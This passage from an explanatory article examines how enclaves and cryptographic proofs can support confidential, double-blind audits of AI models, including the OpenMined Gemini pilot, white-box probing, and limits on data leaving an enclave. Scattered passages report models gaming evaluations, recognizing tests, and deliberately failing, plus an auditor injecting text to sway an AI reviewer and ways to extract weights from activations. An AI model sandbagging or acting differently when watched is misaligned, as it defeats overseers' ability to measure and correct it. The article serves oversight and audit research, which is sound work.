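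Enclaves and cryptographic proofs fail differently. If overheating flips a bit during the calculation, the enclave may sign a wrong result, whereas a cryptographic proof would fail verification. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge certificates, but forging a cryptographic proof would require breaking the underlying mathematics or finding a bug in the verifier. With either method, someone still has to read the test program, because neither checks whether the test is a good one.

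Schnabl and colleagues suggest guarding against broken hardware by running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which certificate to trust. This makes a score harder to fake but a leak more likely, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights and the questions.

A cryptographic proof would avoid the dependence on chip makers, but Russinovich and colleagues point out that whoever produces it must be trusted with all the private inputs. That is a serious drawback for a double-blind test, because a developer producing the proof would see the virology questions, and an auditor producing it would need the weights. An enclave can accept secrets from both, so in principle they could run the proof software inside one. A compromised chip could then still leak their files, but it couldn't fake the score.

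### What cryptographic proofs cost in 2026

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models anyway. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a leading earlier system, needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by a seven-billion-parameter model.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights and works on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A single H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, which is about 72 times slower per GPU than ordinary inference, or 94 times slower at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request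 is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that models normally make when generating text.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves an entire reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, it proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

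| | Enclave certificate | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip, its maker's keys and the software in the enclave | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |
| Who can read the private files | Nobody, if the enclave holds | Whoever produces the proof |
| Extra computation | Under 10% for modern processor enclaves, according to Russinovich and colleagues | 41 to 50 times the inference for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, 72 to 94 times for FlashProve |
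| Size | About 640 bytes for a compressed AMD report | About 19 megabytes for FlashProve, 135 or more for Sable on a full 32-billion-parameter model |
| Software the model runs on | Ordinary AI software | For both systems, a special version that uses only whole numbers |

An overhead of 50 or 90 times would be too expensive for a chatbot with a billion users, but an audit involves far fewer requests. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 300 virology questions would cost about $19. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but probably not enough to deter a regulator. The stronger objection to using cryptographic proofs for audits is now that one side has to see the other's secrets.

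Other methods take less computation but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that commits to all the intermediate values but opens only those along some paths through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4 milliseconds. But each proof also includes the weights along those paths, which a developer with a secret model would not want to hand out repeatedly.

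### From the audited model to the one people use

Suppose the virology test goes well and the regulator permits the release. If the company later serves different weights, the certificate is still valid for the tested weights but does not cover the model people are using. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one being served. Even harmless extra training changes the hash, so each update would need a new audit unless a rule exempted it.

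Users therefore learn something from the audit only if the deployed system attests to the same hash. An app can check this automatically, as WhatsApp's does for Private Processing. But the company would have to run its public service inside enclaves, a much larger commitment than running one audit there.

The protocol's serving stage would also be hard to run at scale as written. Schnabl and colleagues give each user session a new enclave with empty memory so that nothing remains from earlier conversations. Copying even their small model into an enclave took up to two minutes. Commercial services load a large model once and process many users' requests together. A practical version would therefore have to keep the enclave running and rely on its software to separate the users, and someone would have to audit that software too.

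The tested and public versions of a model can behave differently even if their weights match. A company can change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, add or remove a filter, or connect the model to a search engine without changing the weights. In the virology case, the tested version might refuse dangerous questions because of a hidden instruction that the public version lacks. The audit certificate and the serving enclave's report should therefore cover everything that shapes the answers, or at least list what they leave out.

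A signed answer also covers only one exchange, so a company could send users who check certificates to the audited model and everyone else to a cheaper one. If a law mandated attestation, regulators would have to ensure that every official app required it and that no unattested route remained.

Cryptographic proofs could be useful here, because the provider sees users' prompts in most services anyway. The provider could commit to a record of its replies, and a regulator could then ask for proofs of one in a thousand, chosen at random. Even if each proof takes 94 times as much computation as inference, this would add less than 10% to the total computation. The audit certificate would have to include the same commitment to the weights that the proofs use.

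One obstacle is that FlashProve and Sable both prove a whole-number version of the model, which the company would have to serve in place of its normal one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to avoid this by checking each operation against a permitted rounding error, so the company can keep its usual software and number formats. The system is also meant to cover hidden prompts and the amount of reasoning the customer paid for. In calibration runs on five models, it rejected no honest calculations.

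### Does a test of a quantized copy count?

If the audit enclave tested a quantized copy and the company serves the original, the hashes differ. The preparation certificate links the two files by showing that one was made from the other. Schnabl and colleagues say that it lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the copy is "a valid approximation". That claim is too strong, because the certificate shows only where the copy came from. Whether the copy behaves like the original is an empirical question.

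Their own results are mixed. The 4-bit model scored 7.5 points below the 16-bit one on MMLU. Part of the difference was due to formatting, and the enclave's score rises to 57.4% if answers the grading program could not read are excluded. The rates of toxic replies were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, or about 12 and 13 replies out of 500. A sample of that size would easily miss a moderate change in how often a model says something harmful.

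Milder compression lowers scores much less on average. Solberg compared 16-bit models with two common 8-bit versions, FP8 and INT8. For Qwen2.5-32B, the 8-bit versions lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the newer Qwen3-32B, they matched the original on MMLU and scored slightly higher on GSM8K.

But models with similar scores can still behave differently. When Solberg gave Qwen3-32B the GSM8K problems, the original opened 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."). The FP8 version did so 43 times and the INT8 version 324 times, though all three solved about 94% of the problems. The prompts lacked the model's usual chat formatting, which may have made its style unstable. A change of style matters little in a mathematics test, but if quantization similarly changed how often a model refused to help with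 a virus, it would change the behavior the regulator wanted to measure.

Rounding errors are also most likely to change an answer when the model's leading answers were almost equally probable. Solberg found evidence of this in the whole-number versions that Sable proves. The errors were about equally large in all three models, but they flipped more MMLU answers in the Qwen3 models, whose original predictions were less certain. A copy and its original probably disagree most on questions at the limit of the model's ability, such as difficult laboratory questions.

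A test on a weaker copy gives a conservative result if a company is advertising its model's ability, but false reassurance if a regulator is worried about dangerous abilities. A developer that wanted a low virology score could choose the harshest compression allowed, so the regulator should fix the method in advance. The preparation enclave's measurement identifies the quantization program, but some methods also use sample text to decide how to round. The INT8 version in Solberg's comparison used 32,768 tokens of sample text. The certificate would need to include a hash of that text, or the developer could choose text that damages the abilities under test.

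The best solution is to audit the exact file that the company will serve. If customers get an 8-bit version, a score for the 16-bit original only approximates the score of the model they use. Where the served model is too large for the enclave and the auditor has to test a smaller version, the auditor could also run a random sample of the test questions on both versions in a larger or slower enclave and compare the answers one by one. This would at least show how often the two versions disagree, which their average scores can hide.

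## The first double-blind tests of a proprietary model

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on an open model and public benchmarks, so a leak would have harmed nobody. Getting two organizations to put real secrets into the same enclave is harder, because the security staff and lawyers on both sides have to agree. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, organized a rehearsal with harmless files in 2024. Two years later, its software coordinated the first tests of a company's secret language model on an outsider's secret questions.

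### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., 2024) describes the rehearsal, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, when Nvidia's GPU enclaves were still in public beta.

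OpenMined's open-source program PySyft managed the exchange. Each organization set up a server called a Datasite, which held its real file and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher at either organization could write test code using the mock files, then submit it with rules on which files it could use, how it would run and who would get the results. Both sides read and signed the code without seeing each other's real files, and a shared log recorded every step. The Datasites then sent the real files to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the code, released the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

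The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 27 minutes writing the code together and approving it. This is probably close to the minimum, because the test was tiny, the files were public and the reviewers were already on the call. Trask and colleagues also meant to assess how long each organization needed to collect its internal approvals, but they report only the length of the call.

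The participants complained about too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. The rehearsal also fully exposed GPT-2's architecture to the researcher, which a company with a secret model would not accept.

### Gemini in an enclave

Google DeepMind announced the real tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping an outside evaluator's questions in a cryptographic "box" so that nobody can later use them to improve a model's scores. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing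 group, tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

"Frontier-class" is a generous description, since Flash-Lite was the smallest and cheapest model in a family that Google released in 2025. But unlike the 2024 rehearsal, the tests did have secret weights to protect. The claim to be first is also fairly narrow. Trask and colleagues mention in their technical report on the 2026 tests that the MedPerf project had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google enclave service.

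AVERI took its questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote them had signed strict nondisclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards. Singapore's institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

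The tests ran in Confidential Space, Google's service for running programs in enclaves on its cloud. The machine had an Intel processor with TDX and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor gathers the questions and the test code. They confirm that they want to work together.
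2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each uses PySyft on its own computer to request the enclave's signed report and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark. For simple questions and answers, they can just agree on a standard interface.
5. Each uploads its code and its secret files, blacking out any passages of code that it wants to hide.
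6. Each reads the visible part of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose in advance. The enclave then shuts down.

The secret files enter the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. Both sides therefore rely on PySyft to block any run that lacks both approvals, which is one reason to check the signed report first.

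The choice of computer at step 3 matters too. Trask and colleagues suggest Google Colab, an online programming service, as one place to run PySyft. That would be a poor choice for an auditor testing a Google model, because Colab normally runs on Google's servers, where the questions would be in plain text until PySyft encrypted them for the enclave. The technical report does not specify where AVERI ran its copy of PySyft.

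### Who saw the answers

Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff grade them. In some other designs, a program inside the enclave grades the answers and releases only a score. Human graders can judge harmful text more flexibly than a program can, and Google revealed little by releasing the answers, since any customer can get answers from Flash-Lite.

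The same arrangement would have two drawbacks for the virology test. If the model knew how to make a virus more dangerous, its instructions would end up on the auditor's computers, outside the enclave. And the enclave's signature could not cover the grades, because people would assign them later. A regulator would have to trust the auditor's grading or have a second group grade a sample of the same answers.

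Trask and colleagues publish no scores for the model in the technical report, and neither Isaac and colleagues nor OpenMined give any in their announcements. This is understandable because the pilot was mainly a trial of the method, but published scores would have allowed a useful check. Google could have run a set of public questions both in the enclave and through its normal service and published the two scores. A large difference would have suggested that the enclave held a different model or ran it differently.

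The technical report does not include a speed measurement either. It gives an overhead of less than 5%, citing a 2023 post on Nvidia's technical blog.

### Code that neither side wants to show

Imamura's method uses separate enclaves to inspect a developer's secret code. In a double-blind test, the auditor's code may also be secret, because it can reveal how the test works. Each side then has to let code it can't fully read run next to its own files.

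Trask and colleagues propose a simpler approach, based on the fact that every program is made of functions, which are themselves made of smaller functions. At some level, these functions are too elementary to contain trade secrets. A model written entirely with PyTorch or JAX, two public software libraries for AI, is a long series of public operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. The developer's secret is which operations the model uses and in what order.

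Some functions in AI software are designed to send data over a network, while others, such as adding two tables of numbers, can't do so. The developer and the auditor can therefore agree on an allowlist of operations that neither send data out of the enclave nor write it where another program would send it out. The developer blacks out the secret passages of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that these passages call only operations on the list. The auditor receives the visible code and a signed confirmation of the check. In the virology case, the auditor could read the code that takes in a question and returns an answer, but not see the number or arrangement of the model's layers.

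Limiting hidden code to arithmetic suits the developer's code well. It prevents the hidden code from sending the questions back to the developer, provided that the developer doesn't receive the results. Otherwise, the hidden code could write the questions into the results.

The auditor's code is a harder case, because the auditor normally does receive the results. Hidden test code with access to the weights could use ordinary arithmetic to copy them into the results, stealing them without a network connection. Trask and colleagues require that the auditor's list also exclude operations that leak the developer's intellectual property, but they don't explain how to identify such operations. Addition, for example, can be used to count correct answers or to help copy a weights file. The developer would probably have to limit which data the auditor's code could reach and how much it could return,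 as well as which operations it could call.

The allowlist also doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model properly. A developer that wanted a low virology score could use permitted multiplications to weaken one layer of the network, and every operation would still pass the check. To rule this out, the regulator would need evidence that the hidden code in the test is the code the developer uses to serve the public.

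### What the pilot left to trust

The allowlist could not cover all of Gemini's code because some of the model's operations are Google's own and do not exist in any public library. The team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering for this project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. The team told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement, but the pilot did not test the allowlist on the code for which it matters most.

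The risk may have been lower because the program that served Gemini didn't need a network connection. It exchanged data with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. It might still have been able to open a network connection, depending on the restrictions that the enclave's other software placed on it.

That software included an operating system supplied by Google. Google publishes its source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody else can rebuild a particular version and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys as an input. AVERI therefore had to trust Google that the program it received matched the published source. Trask and colleagues point out that if the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could get in after the enclave had produced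 its signed report and change the code. For this reason, an enclave's operating system has to have remote login, keyboard and screen switched off.

Finally, the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. In the design Trask and colleagues describe earlier in the paper, each participant checks the chip maker's signature itself, without having to trust a central service. They acknowledge that the pilot's arrangement requires more trust in Google, and say future work will return to these problems.

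They are more optimistic about a possible future use in testing advanced models on cybersecurity. They speculate that if such a model tried to alter its own weights or the software that confines it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. An ordinary enclave would not do this, because the hardware measures software as it loads, and later changes in memory don't affect that measurement. Someone would have to add a program that kept checking the software during the test, and a model that had broken into the system might be able to disable it.

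### Google as developer and host

Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. A typical cloud customer has some reason to share that assumption, because neither company cares much about that customer's files. But in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model under test, so it was the one company with an obvious interest in the questions.

| What the auditor depended on | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
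|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic, using the public GPT-2 | Google |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor maker | AMD | Intel |
| GPU maker | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Software coordinating the test | OpenMined | OpenMined |

If everything else had followed the design, AVERI would still have had good protection. Google could have read the questions only with help from Intel or Nvidia, or by breaking their chips. Help from one company, or a way to break its chip, might have been enough, since the questions pass through both the processor and the GPU. Being the host would have made a physical attack easier for Google but would not have given it the chip makers' keys.

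The shortfalls weaken this protection considerably, because each gives Google a possible way to read the questions without anyone's help. Google could sign a report for a machine whose protection was off, supply an altered operating system, or hide a leak in the operations that AVERI couldn't inspect. The auditor therefore largely had to trust Google not to cheat, rather than rely on two companies not colluding. The pilot's software did include Nvidia's own tools for checking the GPU, but these ran inside the virtual machine, so AVERI could trust their result only as far as it trusted Google's report on what the virtual machine contained.

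There is no sign that Google did any of this, and the safety scores of a cheap model would not have been worth the risk. The enclave also gave AVERI protection that a contract alone does not. Much of the danger to a benchmark comes from accidents, such as a server logging the questions and an engineer later adding the log to training data. An enclave prevents such accidents even if the host built most of it, and it would also stop a curious employee who could not change Google's signing service or operating system.

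Google took much less risk than the auditor, because its weights stayed on its own cloud and it did not have to rely on another company's data center to protect them. The pilot therefore shows that an auditor will put secret questions into a developer's enclave, but not that a developer will put secret weights into an enclave run by someone else. The rehearsal was closer to a neutral arrangement because its host, Microsoft, was neither the developer nor the auditor, but it involved no secrets.

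An auditor could regain much of the lost protection without moving the weights if it checked Intel's and Nvidia's signatures itself and insisted on an operating system that outsiders can rebuild. Google's private operations would still be a problem, but the auditor could ask a third party to review the code under a nondisclosure agreement, or use a program outside the model's control to block every connection except the one that carries the answers.

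OpenMined also has ties to Google. Andrew Trask, the paper's first author, lists both organizations as affiliations, and OpenMined lists Google among the early funders of PySyft. These ties matter less than the attestation service does, because PySyft is open source and auditors can read its code. They are still a reason to want an account of the pilot from someone who did not take part, since half of the technical report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google and the rest with its partners.

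### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues conclude that computing cost is no longer the main obstacle to double-blind tests. The slow parts are the legal agreements, the code review and the coordination between the people involved. In the rehearsal, agreeing on the computation took more than 20 times as long as running it. They do not report how long the 2026 pilot took, so it is hard to judge the burden on an auditor with a small staff and a deadline.

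Some of the work has little to do with cryptography. Each organization in the rehearsal had to change its firewall rules to let the others' servers connect, and both sides had to approve the connections. OpenMined lists other difficulties from its earlier projects, such as organizations that update their software at different times or may have conflicting security requirements for a shared machine. Someone also has to write code that will work on files they are not allowed to see, which is why the mock versions are useful.

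Much of this work should take less effort with repetition. Once a company's lawyers have approved a contract and its engineers have approved a standard interface for sending questions to a model, the next auditor can reuse both. The Singapore test, which used the same model as AVERI's, would have been a good opportunity to measure how much effort reuse saves. Tests that need new code each time will benefit less, because someone has to read the code.

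Trask and colleagues eventually want to automate hash and key checks and give users something like the browser padlock that the participants asked for in 2024. That would help auditors who have no attestation specialists. But a padlock would mislead users if it showed only that the attestation had passed, because the attestation in the Google pilot could pass while Google was both signing and verifying it. A useful version would also have to show who had signed the report, who could rebuild the software, and which parts of the code nobody outside the company had checked.

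## Letting auditors study a model's internals without copying it

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI and Singapore's institute saw only the model's answers, so they could not have distinguished a model that didn't know an answer from one that deliberately failed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early case for also examining the model's internals in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Charnock and colleagues would mostly reserve white-box access for special cases, such as a model far more capable than its predecessors, but they also consider it suitable where privacy-preserving tools can support it.

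An enclave could let auditors study a model's internals without copying it, because their software can take measurements inside the model while the weights stay sealed. But auditors need some results to leave the enclave, and every measurement depends on the weights. The developer therefore has to work out how much information about the weights those results contain.

### What each measurement gives away

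A language model represents each token between layers as a list of numbers called activations, several thousand long in a large model. Auditors can train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the model is lying. In the virology test, a probe might help tell a deliberate wrong answer from ignorance. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to counter this, including when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention being tested.

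The length of the list is the model's width, a basic design choice that a developer may want to keep secret. Activations can also expose the weights themselves. The last layer of a model multiplies a list of activations *h* by a table of weights *U* to get a score for every possible next token:

*z* = *U h*

Suppose the width is 6,000. An auditor who collects *h* and *z* for 6,000 tokens, around ten pages of text, normally has enough equations to solve for *U*. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, *U* has 900 million weights. The other layers are harder to recover because they do more than multiply by a matrix, but records of their inputs and outputs would still help.

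Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. The auditor adds a list of numbers that strengthens or weakens some tendency and observes how the answers change. In the virology case, the auditor could weaken the tendency to refuse and check whether the knowledge is still there. Someone who can both steer one layer and read the next can change one number at a time and record the effect on every number in the next layer. At a width of 6,000, that takes 6,000 requests and produces a table of 36 million responses, which describes in detail how the layer behaves near the original activations. A developer might reasonably allow steering and reading separately but forbid combining them.

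Input gradients show how much a small change in each part of the prompt would affect a chosen output, such as the probability of a refusal. An auditor can use them to find the words that trigger the refusal, or to search for a prompt that gets around it. For a model with only one layer and one output, *s* = *w* · *x*, the gradient with respect to *x* is *w*, the complete set of weights. A gradient from a deep model mixes the effects of many layers, so each one reveals far less about the weights, but an attacker could collect thousands of them.

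Many of the largest models are also divided into "experts", groups of weights within each layer. A small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. If virology questions go to the same experts before and after safety training, that is weak evidence that the knowledge survived. Anyone who sees the routing records can also tell how many experts the model has and how many it uses at once. Someone building a cheaper imitation could use the records to learn which experts matter least.

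### A fixed menu of measurements

Alejandro Tlaie developed a design for such tests at Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had examined the security problems and possible safeguards in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. A later Pour Demain whitepaper and a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, set out the architecture.

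Once both sides have loaded their files, the auditor's code requests measurements through what the ICML paper calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which returns "analytical signals" but not the weights. The options in the whitepaper are activations, steering, expert routing and input gradients. Egress control restricts and records any data that leaves the enclave.

Trask and colleagues' allowlist does not solve the problem of test code copying the weights into its results. Showing the code only the measurements helps, because it would first have to reconstruct the weights, which is slower and easier to limit.

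The permitted operations don't include fine-tuning, so an auditor still can't directly test whether a little extra training would bring back dangerous knowledge. Steering may uncover some of the same abilities, but it doesn't show how easily someone who stole the model could restore them.

The ICML paper judges the enclave technology ready for production, but describes the measurement layer as a design that still "requires implementation and empirical validation". It recommends a small pilot facility and gives three options for hosting it, since developers will differ in whom they trust to run one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a similar gap across the field between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

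The nearest existing software is vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It adds two of the four measurements, activations and steering, to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, describes runs on models of up to a trillion parameters, but not inside enclaves. That scale matters because some behavior may not appear in smaller models. The announcement cites a study by Read and colleagues that found a model of about 750 billion parameters gaming its evaluations and a trillion-parameter model recognizing when it was being evaluated. The study did not find the same behavior in smaller models.

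The institute built the tool for research on open models, so it doesn't hide anything and sends raw activations back to the user. In the examples in the *vLLM-lens* package documentation, the user also specifies layers by number and supplies complete steering vectors, which requires knowing the model's depth and width. A confidential version could accept a request for "a layer about halfway through" and calculate the steering vector inside the enclave from two sets of example prompts. Trask and colleagues also leave masking a model's internal architecture to future work.

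### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain ran vllm-lens in an enclave with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on the blog of Tinfoil, which sells the confidential platform used for the test.

With vllm-lens attached, confidential-computing mode increased the run time by 33.4%, which reduced throughput by 25% (1 − 1/1.334). In ordinary serving without the tool, the mode increased the run time by 6.7% and reduced throughput by about 6%.

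McCann-Sayles and Verma also give a more detailed comparison for another model, which they do not name:

| Setup | Time, unprotected | Time, confidential | Increase in time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 10% |
| vLLM without recorded GPU instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | 25% |
| vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 28% |

The middle row accounts for most of the difference. vLLM normally records a long sequence of GPU instructions and replays it with one command, but vllm-lens has to switch this off, so the processor sends each instruction separately over an encrypted link. The code that copies out the activations adds only a few points. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recordings only for the layers under study, but nobody had built that version when they wrote.

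The percentages understate how much the tool slows the work, because each row compares the same setup with and without the enclave. An auditor using vllm-lens in the enclave needed 2.168 seconds for work that ordinary, unprotected vLLM did in 0.445, nearly five times as long. Most of this slowdown comes from vllm-lens itself, which took about three and a half times as long as ordinary vLLM even on the unprotected machine. The institute's own benchmark, which used 1,000 prompts on a 30-billion-parameter model, found the tool only about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM, probably because processing many prompts together kept the GPU busier between instructions. McCann-Sayles and Verma give only percentages for GLM-5.1, so the total slowdown there is unclear.

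The overhead of confidential computing would have to be very large to matter for an audit. On 20 H100 GPUs running without it, the institute applied three lie-detection probes to 371 conversations with GLM-5, a model of almost the same size, in under six minutes. If confidential computing added a third to that time, the run would take less than two minutes longer.

The smaller overhead figure gets more publicity, but it covers only prompts and answers. OpenMined, which Tlaie joined in September 2026, reports "5–7% extra inference time" on a 744-billion-parameter model in *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), its announcement for a November event in Brussels. The comparable figure for access to activations is 33%, and the announcement argues that auditors need more than prompts and answers. The event also included a proposal for a European pilot, and European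 Commission officials were on the panel.

Tinfoil has a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, so an independent replication would be useful. Its other measurements are at least consistent with this one. Verma and Drean (2026) found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that switching off recorded instructions added roughly 25 to 35 percentage points to the increase in time per token.

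A larger gap is that the published figures measure speed but not whether the weights stay secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but they describe no attempt to get the weights past those controls. GLM-5.1 would suit such a test because its weights are public. Testers could compare whatever they extracted with the published weights, and a successful extraction would harm nobody.

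### What a size limit can prevent

The simplest egress control is a cap on how much data can leave the enclave. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 GB. If the enclave releases at most 1 GB a day, copying the uncompressed weights would take just over two years, by which time the model would probably be well behind the frontier.

An attacker could shorten this time to about a year by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. Ten auditors who each had their own allowance and secretly cooperated could take the full file in 75 days. The cap therefore has to apply to everyone with access to the model combined, over the model's whole life.

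It also restricts honest work. Suppose the virology test produces 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each, from a hypothetical model with 80 layers, a width of 6,000 and two bytes per activation:

| What the auditor takes out | Size | Share of the 1 GB daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer | 288 GB | 288 days |
| Activations from one layer | 3.6 GB | about 4 days |
| One probe score per token | 0.6 MB | 0.06% of one day |
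| One probe score per answer | 600 bytes | almost nothing |

A complete record of one modest test would take more than nine months to export, and some methods need far more data. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* discusses collecting activations on three billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. For the same hypothetical model, a single layer's activations on that many tokens would total 36 terabytes and take almost a century to export from the enclave.

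The auditor should therefore do its analysis inside the trusted execution environment and take out only the conclusions. This lets the developer set a much lower cap on outgoing data. At one megabyte a day, which is ample for probe scores, copying GLM-5.1 would take about 2,000 years.

But no usable size limit can keep in some of the most valuable facts about a model, because they are very short. A model's depth, width and number of experts would fit in a text message. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive.

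A competitor can also train a new model to imitate the answers without copying the original's weights. At about four bytes per token, a gigabyte of plain text holds about 250 million tokens, so a month at 1 GB a day would provide around 7.5 billion examples of the model choosing its next token. An audit adds little risk if the model is already on sale, because customers can collect answers too. It adds more if the model is unreleased or is a version without its safety filters. Access to activations increases the risk further, since a student model can learn to match the original's internal calculations as well as its words.

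### Making the results less revealing

Aggregation, the release of totals and averages only, cuts the most data at the least cost. The enclave could report that a lie-detection probe responded to 12% of the virology answers and keep the individual scores. An auditor can undo a careless version of this by requesting the average for 300 answers and then for 299 of them:

300 × (average of 300) − 299 × (average of 299) = the missing answer's score

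The enclave would need to refuse groups that overlap this closely. An auditor who sees only averages could miss unusual cases. Three alarming answers out of 300 barely change an average, but they may be the ones the regulator most needs to know about. One compromise would be to let the auditor see a small, fixed number of individual results without the activations.

Adding random noise to each result makes it harder to solve for exact weights. If the noise were fresh each time, an auditor could repeat a request *n* times and average the results, reducing the error by a factor of √*n*. The enclave can prevent this by returning the same noisy result for the same request, but an auditor might get around that by making small changes to the request. Noise also increases the number of test questions an auditor needs. If the noise has the same variance as the scores, the auditor needs twice as many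 questions for an equally precise average, and good secret questions are scarce. Noise does little to prevent imitation, because a model trained to imitate the original can learn from slightly noisy examples.

A limit on the number of requests hinders both repeated requests and systematic mapping of a layer. In the steering example, a limit of 500 requests would leave the attacker with a twelfth of the table. But interpretability research involves trial and error, because an auditor rarely knows in advance which layer holds the useful signal and may try dozens before finding a probe that works. The limit should therefore be strict for results that leave the environment and generous for calculations that stay inside. Even then, the auditor has to choose requests carefully, and the regulator should have a say in the limit because a developer that wanted a shallow audit could set it too low.

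Human reviewers can catch what automatic rules miss, but they are slow. If each request takes a working day to approve, an auditor with one week, as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, gets about five rounds. Developer staff would be the best judges of what a result reveals about the model, but they could also learn what the auditor was testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular, and review by the developer would have the same problem. A neutral reviewer avoids this but adds another party that both sides must trust. No reviewer can tell by looking at 10,000 decimals whether someone has hidden weights in the last digits. Reviewers would do better to approve the analysis code beforehand and have the enclave round its results to two or three digits.

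An AI model could take over some of the review, since it can read both sides' secrets inside the enclave without any person seeing them. *Auditor in a box* describes an open-source language model in an enclave that carries out commands both parties have approved, and *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI agent in an enclave as the auditor. An AI reviewer could answer in seconds, which would suit exploratory work much better than a daily approval meeting. It would also make mistakes, and a dishonest auditor could insert text into its results to persuade the reviewer to approve them. If the reviewer is an open model, the auditor can practice on its own copy first.

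## Re-running claims about training data and past computation

Tests on a finished model cannot establish how the developer made it. The company in the virology case might tell the regulator that it removed every virology paper from its training data, or that last month's logs all came from the model that passed the audit. The evidence for these claims is in files the developer won't show outsiders, and repeating a frontier training run would cost about as much as the original.

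A verifier can repeat small, randomly chosen pieces of the developer's past computation and compare the results with the developer's records. If an enclave repeats them and makes the comparison, the verifier can check the records without reading them.

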